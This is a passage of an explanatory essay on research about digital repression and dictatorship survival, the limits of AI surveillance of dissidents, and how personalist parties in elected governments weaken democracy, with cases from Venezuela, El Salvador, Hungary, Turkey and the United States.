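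"The Digital Dictators" reported that 37 of the 91 dictatorships in power for more than a year between 2000 and 2017 had collapsed, and that the survivors had used more digital repression. But the survivors also had more digital capacity, and a state that can run a national internet filter can probably collect taxes and pay its police too, which may help it survive.

In the working paper they tried to separate the two. In a pooled model, which compares regimes with one another as well as over time, one more unit of digital repression was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, compared with an average risk of 3.7 percent. The association for digital capacity was larger, at about 2 points. The result for repression was not statistically significant under other common methods. The within-regime estimate was close to zero, so there was no clear sign that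 a regime became safer when it increased digital repression.

If the risk stays the same every year, a regime's chance of surviving ten years is (1 − risk)^10. The estimates would then imply:

| | Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of surviving ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average regime | 3.7% | 69% |
| One unit more digital repression, pooled estimate | 2.4% | 78% |
| One unit more digital repression, within-regime estimate | 3.3% | 71% |

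If the pooled effect were causal, it would be important, saving about nine in every hundred regimes over a decade. Digital repression seems unlikely to do that by preventing protests. A drop from 58 to 53 percent means about 9 percent fewer years with a protest. Protests caused 23 percent of collapses, so if those collapses fell by the same proportion, total collapses would fall by about 2 percent, lowering the yearly risk from 3.7 to 3.6 percent. Only the largest protest estimate, applied also to regimes that lost elections, would produce an effect as large as the pooled one.

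The null result is also weak evidence, because the models include only 35 collapses, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Frantz and colleagues acknowledge this, and write in the appendix that the results offer "little support" for the idea that digital repression stabilizes dictatorships. In *The Tools of Dictatorship*, a later summary for general readers, Frantz described the link between digital repression and longer rule as a correlation, which is about as much as the paper supports.

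### Later evidence

The article was partly wrong about China. The three described a system that uses AI to give people "social credit scores" and rewards or punishes them accordingly. Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, calls the idea of a score for every citizen "more bogeyman than reality". The national system mainly keeps files on whether people and companies obey the law, according to MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, and the authorities ended most local experiments with points or made them voluntary. Some local scores do exist, and SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* counts 19 cities out of about 330 with their own systems. The error weakens the article's main example of digital rewards but does not affect the statistics, because the index does not include social credit.

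In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) raise a more general objection to the claim that AI can find dissidents before they act. They imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is 99 percent accurate, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then either ignore most of the alerts or harass thousands of people who had caused no trouble. If they make the system less sensitive, they miss more real threats.

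Even so, the system would be useful to a secret police force. About one in 1,000 of the people it flags is a threat, compared with one in 100,000 of everyone scanned, and officers can investigate the 10,000 people flagged. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, but greater accuracy would. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the false alarms would fall to about 100. Their stronger point is that accuracy is hard to maintain, because people learn to use code words or leave their phones at home, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors.

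They also accept that AI is good at identifying people the state already suspects. During a bank scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' pandemic health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. The *Foreign Affairs* article described this kind of control over movement, but the episode also taught people to distrust the codes. In Iran, street cameras that detected women without a hijab did not prevent an uprising in all 31 provinces in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to extreme violence, which may have killed more than 30,000 people.

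Bangladesh's regime ranked near the top of the digital repression index for the years to 2017. When student protests spread in July 2024, the government cut off the internet for days and the police killed hundreds of people, but the government still fell, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country on 5 August. Tunisia's old regime, which fell to protest in 2011, had ranked even higher. These cases suggest that digital repression is less effective once a protest has become very large, though two cases are too few to overturn an average.

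Coups have also become more common since 2020. Many, including Niger's in 2023, removed elected governments and so would not count as the fall of a dictatorship. Gabon is more relevant, because the data set records a single autocratic regime there from 1960. The government cut off the internet during the election of August 2023, but this did not stop the presidential guard from deposing Ali Bongo days later. Under the coding rules, the coup ended the regime only if the guard's commander, who took over, relied on a different group of supporters.

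## Personal rule in elected governments, 2021–2026

In the twentieth century, most dictatorships began when soldiers, rebels or foreign armies seized power. In this century, they have more often begun when an elected leader dismantled democracy, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela. Wright, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor noticed in their data that such takeovers were becoming more common than coups and often led to one-man rule. They wanted to know whether personalism, which they had measured in dictatorships, could help identify the elected leaders most likely to dismantle democracy.

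### An index for democracies

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021), in *Personalism in Democracies*, a report for the philanthropic organization Luminate, scored the leaders of the world's democracies for each year from 1991 to 2020. Few elected leaders personally control an army, so their index, unlike the one for dictatorships, deals mainly with the leader's party.

It has ten indicators. Eight describe the leader's career before taking office: whether he created the party that backed him, how long he had belonged to an established party, which national, local or party posts he had held, and whether he had ever held office as an independent. The other two are expert judgements, which can change while he governs, of how far the party serves its leader's personal will and how far the government portrays him as an extraordinary person.

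The timing matters because measures of a leader's conduct in office can overlap with the damage they are supposed to explain. If a president abuses journalists in his speeches, one researcher may count the speeches as populism and another as an attack on democracy. Populism will then seem to predict the attack, although both are the same speeches. A president's earlier career can't result from what he later does in power, but the two could share a cause. Voters who have lost faith in the old parties, for example, may both elect a newcomer and tolerate his power grabs.

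Whether a leader created his own party is among the most informative indicators of personalism. In the statistical model, a one-point rise in personalism (about one standard deviation) multiplies the odds that a leader created his party by about 12, but the odds that he once held office as an independent by only 1.7. Long service in an established party is about as informative as having created one, but it indicates low personalism.

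Venezuela's scores illustrate this. Carlos Andrés Pérez (−1.34) and Ramón José Velásquez (−1.02) both rose through one of the country's oldest parties. Rafael Caldera (1.30) had fallen out with the party he co-founded decades earlier and created another for the 1993 election. Chávez, who also founded his own party, scored 2.55. A high score is only a warning, since Caldera handed over power at the end of his term.

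### Whether digital tools feed personalism

Frantz and colleagues also wrote that digital tools were helping to make democracies more personalist. They tested this with the index of digital repression they had used for dictatorships. Both repression and personalism had been rising since 2000, so a simple correlation would have shown little. Instead they estimated two equations:

Personalism this year = a × personalism last year + b × digital repression last year + controls

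Digital repression this year = c × digital repression last year + d × personalism last year + controls

The coefficient b should be positive if digital repression leads to personalism, and d should be positive if personalist leaders turn to digital repression. The controls included the state's digital capacity, the age of the democracy and worldwide changes from year to year.

With 411 leaders in the data, b was 0.04 and d was almost exactly zero. An increase of one standard deviation in digital repression went with an increase of 0.04 standard deviations in personalism a year later. That is small, but personalism carries over strongly from year to year, so if the increase in repression lasted, the yearly increases in personalism would eventually add up to about 0.3. When they removed constant differences between countries, b rose to 0.19 and d stayed near zero. Other statistical methods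 also gave positive values for b.

The weakness is in the index, where a leader's score can change during his term only through the two expert judgements. Frantz and colleagues warn that experts who rate how a leader is portrayed may be influenced by his propaganda or digital repression. If so, part of the association comes from experts reacting to the same censorship twice. A cleaner test would leave out the portrayal rating.

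The test also doesn't cover AI or how politicians use social media. Frantz suspects that social media matters more. In Democracy Paradox's *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies' Latest Threat* (2026), she offered what she called a hunch, that candidates once needed local party branches to reach voters across a country but can now reach them directly.

### How a leader's own party weakens democracy

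The three developed the argument in *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), a book about personalist parties, which exist mainly to advance their leader's career. A president who wants more power needs legislators to pass his bills and officials to carry them out. Most of these people belong to his party, so they are the first who could stop him.

Politicians in an established party often have good reason to restrain their leader. Many won office before he became leader and hope to hold it after he has gone, so they will lose votes at later elections if he disgraces the party. In Democracy Works' *How elected strongmen weaken democracy* (2024), Wright gave the example of John McCain and Mitt Romney. Both accepted the defeat of Republican candidates they had supported, partly because they could expect to run as Republicans later.

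Politicians in a party that the leader founded have no such prospects. He usually controls the money and the nominations, and the party may not outlive his career. Those who want to resist him will find it hard, because they have little experience working together and no strong local branches behind them. He can then take over the courts or weaken the legislature without a revolt in his own party.

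Voters are also less likely to object. Few people have time to study whether a change to the courts endangers democracy, so they look to politicians they trust. If everyone in the governing party defends the change, the party's supporters may see nothing wrong. Wright added that a party without local branches often disappears after a defeat, which gives its members a strong reason not to accept losing.

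El Salvador under Nayib Bukele is one of the book's main cases. Two parties had dominated the country for decades, and gang violence made daily life dangerous. Bukele built a following on social media and founded his own party, Nuevas Ideas. It registered too late for the 2019 election, so he won the presidency on a smaller party's ticket. The old parties still controlled the legislature and could obstruct him, even after he sent soldiers into the chamber in February 2020.

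Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, won a large majority in 2021. Its legislators helped remove the five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber on their first day in session. The replacements allowed Bukele to seek a second consecutive term, which he won in 2024. Frantz counts El Salvador as a dictatorship from that year, because the government harassed the opposition and used state resources in the campaign.

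The sequence fits the theory well, since the same president met resistance from one legislature and none from the next. But Bukele was also extremely popular, largely because crime had fallen, so legislators from an established party might also have hesitated to oppose him.

The 2021 report compares many more leaders:

| | Leader created the party | Party chose the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Average democracy score (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.74 |
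| Share of years with democracy at least 10% below the level the leader inherited | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| Share of years in which democracy collapsed | 3.1% | 0.9% |

New and weak democracies elect more leaders of this kind and are more likely to collapse anyway. Frantz and colleagues therefore compared leaders within the same country and adjusted for the level of democracy each inherited. A one-standard-deviation increase in personalism raised the yearly risk of a steep decline by about 1.5 percentage points, which is large compared with the average risk of 1.2 percent. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.3 to 2.7 points, because only 27 leaders presided over such a decline. The figures for collapse also include some military coups, such as the one that removed Evo Morales in Bolivia in 2019. A coup against a leader is weak evidence that his party failed to restrain him.

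### What happens to the state

If nobody in the party restrains the leader, civil servants should be among the first affected. Li and Wright (2023) found in *How Personalist Parties Undermine State Capacity in Democracies* that personalist parties make public administration less impartial, especially when they hold a legislative majority. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary replaced almost everyone in the top four levels of the central bureaucracy after 2010. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government in Turkey dismissed or detained perhaps 100,000 public employees after the failed coup of 2016.

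Li and Wright found no effect on the state's ability to raise revenue or control its territory. A leader who wants loyal officials still needs taxes and secure borders, and Hungary's public revenue did not fall significantly relative to its economy. A government can therefore lose its impartiality and still score well on common measures of state capacity.

### Populism and polarization as rival explanations

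Many scholars blame populism for the same damage. Orbán and Erdoğan led personalist parties, but they also claimed to speak for ordinary people against a corrupt elite. Frantz replies that experts often call a leader populist only after he has begun to harm democracy. She cites Macky Sall of Senegal, who governed through a party he controlled and tried to weaken limits on his power, even though the populist was his opponent.

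The 2021 report offers some support. When the model of democratic collapse included the party's populism at the leader's first election, the estimate for personalism barely changed and the one for populism was close to zero. But the comparison favors personalism, because whether a leader founded a party is a matter of record, while experts have to judge how populist it is. A less accurate measure tends to look less important, even if what it measures matters just as much.

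Emmanuel Macron is a harder case for the theory, because he created a party for his own campaign and French democracy did not deteriorate much. Frantz suggests that Macron was unusual in appointing experienced people with careers of their own. This fits the book's mechanism, but it means that the warning sign visible on election day is incomplete, because observers would also have to wait to see whom the leader appoints.

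Another explanation is polarization. Milan Svolik argued in *Polarization versus Democracy* (2019) that voters in a divided country will forgive attacks on democracy if the alternative is victory for the other side. In Democracy Paradox's *Susan Stokes on Democratic Backsliders* (2025), Susan Stokes argued that economic inequality increases polarization and so helps populists. The within-country comparisons in the 2021 report control for lasting differences in inequality between countries, but not for inequality that rises over time.

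Wright and his coauthors argue that leaders produce much of the polarization themselves. *Democratic Backsliding and Endogenous Polarization* (Gopal, Frantz and colleagues, 2023), a draft that Wright co-wrote, sets out the reasoning. When a president attacks the courts, his opponents like him less. His supporters hear the accusations, don't want to believe them, and think of worse things the other party has done. Disliking his opponents more lets them keep supporting him while still valuing democracy. The effect should be strongest if politicians in his party defend the attack, as they usually do in personalist parties.

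The draft describes a June 2023 experiment in the United States in which Republicans read a statement by Donald Trump and Democrats read one by Joe Biden. In some versions the leader responded to an unwelcome ruling by proposing to fire judges or add new ones, while in the control version he proposed more vacation time for judges. Some participants also read that a politician from their own party had endorsed or condemned the attack on the courts. The researchers then asked how participants felt about each party. They also used election surveys from 39 countries and expert ratings of polarization in 100, and reported that the evidence as a whole supported their argument. In 2025, *Political Behavior* accepted an article with the same title by Frantz, Kendall-Taylor, Caner Şimşek and Wright, according to Penn State.

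The experiment can isolate the effect of a single statement, but that effect may not last. Wright has noted that experiments that reduce hostility between parties have little long-term effect, and the same could be true of experiments that increase it, though a real president can repeat the attack every week.

Chong and Gradstein, in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, found that polarization rises before democracies collapse. This seems to support Svolik's explanation, but it also fits Wright's, because an elected leader usually spends years weakening the courts and the press before democracy ends. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to date the leader's first attack on these institutions and check whether polarization was already rising. Both could also be right, with each attack increasing polarization and so making the next attack easier.

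### The United States and its rivals

The index's best-known warning sign, a leader who founded his own party, does not apply to Trump. But the Republican Party scored 0.7 on a personalism scale from 0 to 1 during his first presidency, while the Democrats scored 0.0 under Biden. In the 2024 interview, Wright said Republicans had saved American democracy in 2020. Local party officials in states such as Georgia and Arizona refused to change the vote count, and Vice President Mike Pence refused to overturn the result.

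Wright doubted that it would happen again. He argued that Trump used the false claim of a stolen election to test loyalty, and that politicians who repeated it became more dependent on him because fewer people outside his movement would take them seriously.

By late 2025, Wright thought the Republican Party had become much more personalist. In Gultasli's *Prof. Wright*, an interview for the European Center for Populism Studies, he pointed to Trump's political fund of more than $200 million, his power over nominations and his preference for appointees who owed him their careers. Wright worried most about the growth of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which he feared Trump could use to intimidate voters or seize ballot boxes. He also said that local control of police and elections still protected the United States, and that its purges were far smaller than those in Turkey or Hungary.

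When the conversation turned to technology, Wright talked about social media rather than AI. He opposed laws against disinformation because governments can use them to silence critics. He suggested requiring companies to pay people for their data and enforcing competition law against the largest platforms. He did not claim to know that either would work.

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2025) had applied their ideas to foreign policy that October, the week Trump met Xi Jinping, in a *New York Times* essay, *A New Era of Strongman Rulers Is Upon Us*. They argued that leaders with few constraints at home can easily make deals but also break them. Such leaders' threats are hard to believe for the same reason, and advisers who only agree with them may let them blunder into war, as Vladimir Putin did in Ukraine.

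Much of the research behind this concerns dictators. The essay goes too far when it describes Trump and Xi as equally free of domestic constraints. Wright told Gultasli soon afterwards that federal judges, including some from Trump's own party, were still resisting him, and that investors had helped protect the central bank.

Since summer 2026 Wright has directed Penn State's new Center for Research on Democratic Resilience, which supports comparative research on how political orders emerge, endure and adapt. The McCourtney Institute for Democracy lists Trent Ollerenshaw, who studies American public opinion, as the center's first junior faculty fellow. The center plans to hold its first research conference in spring 2027.
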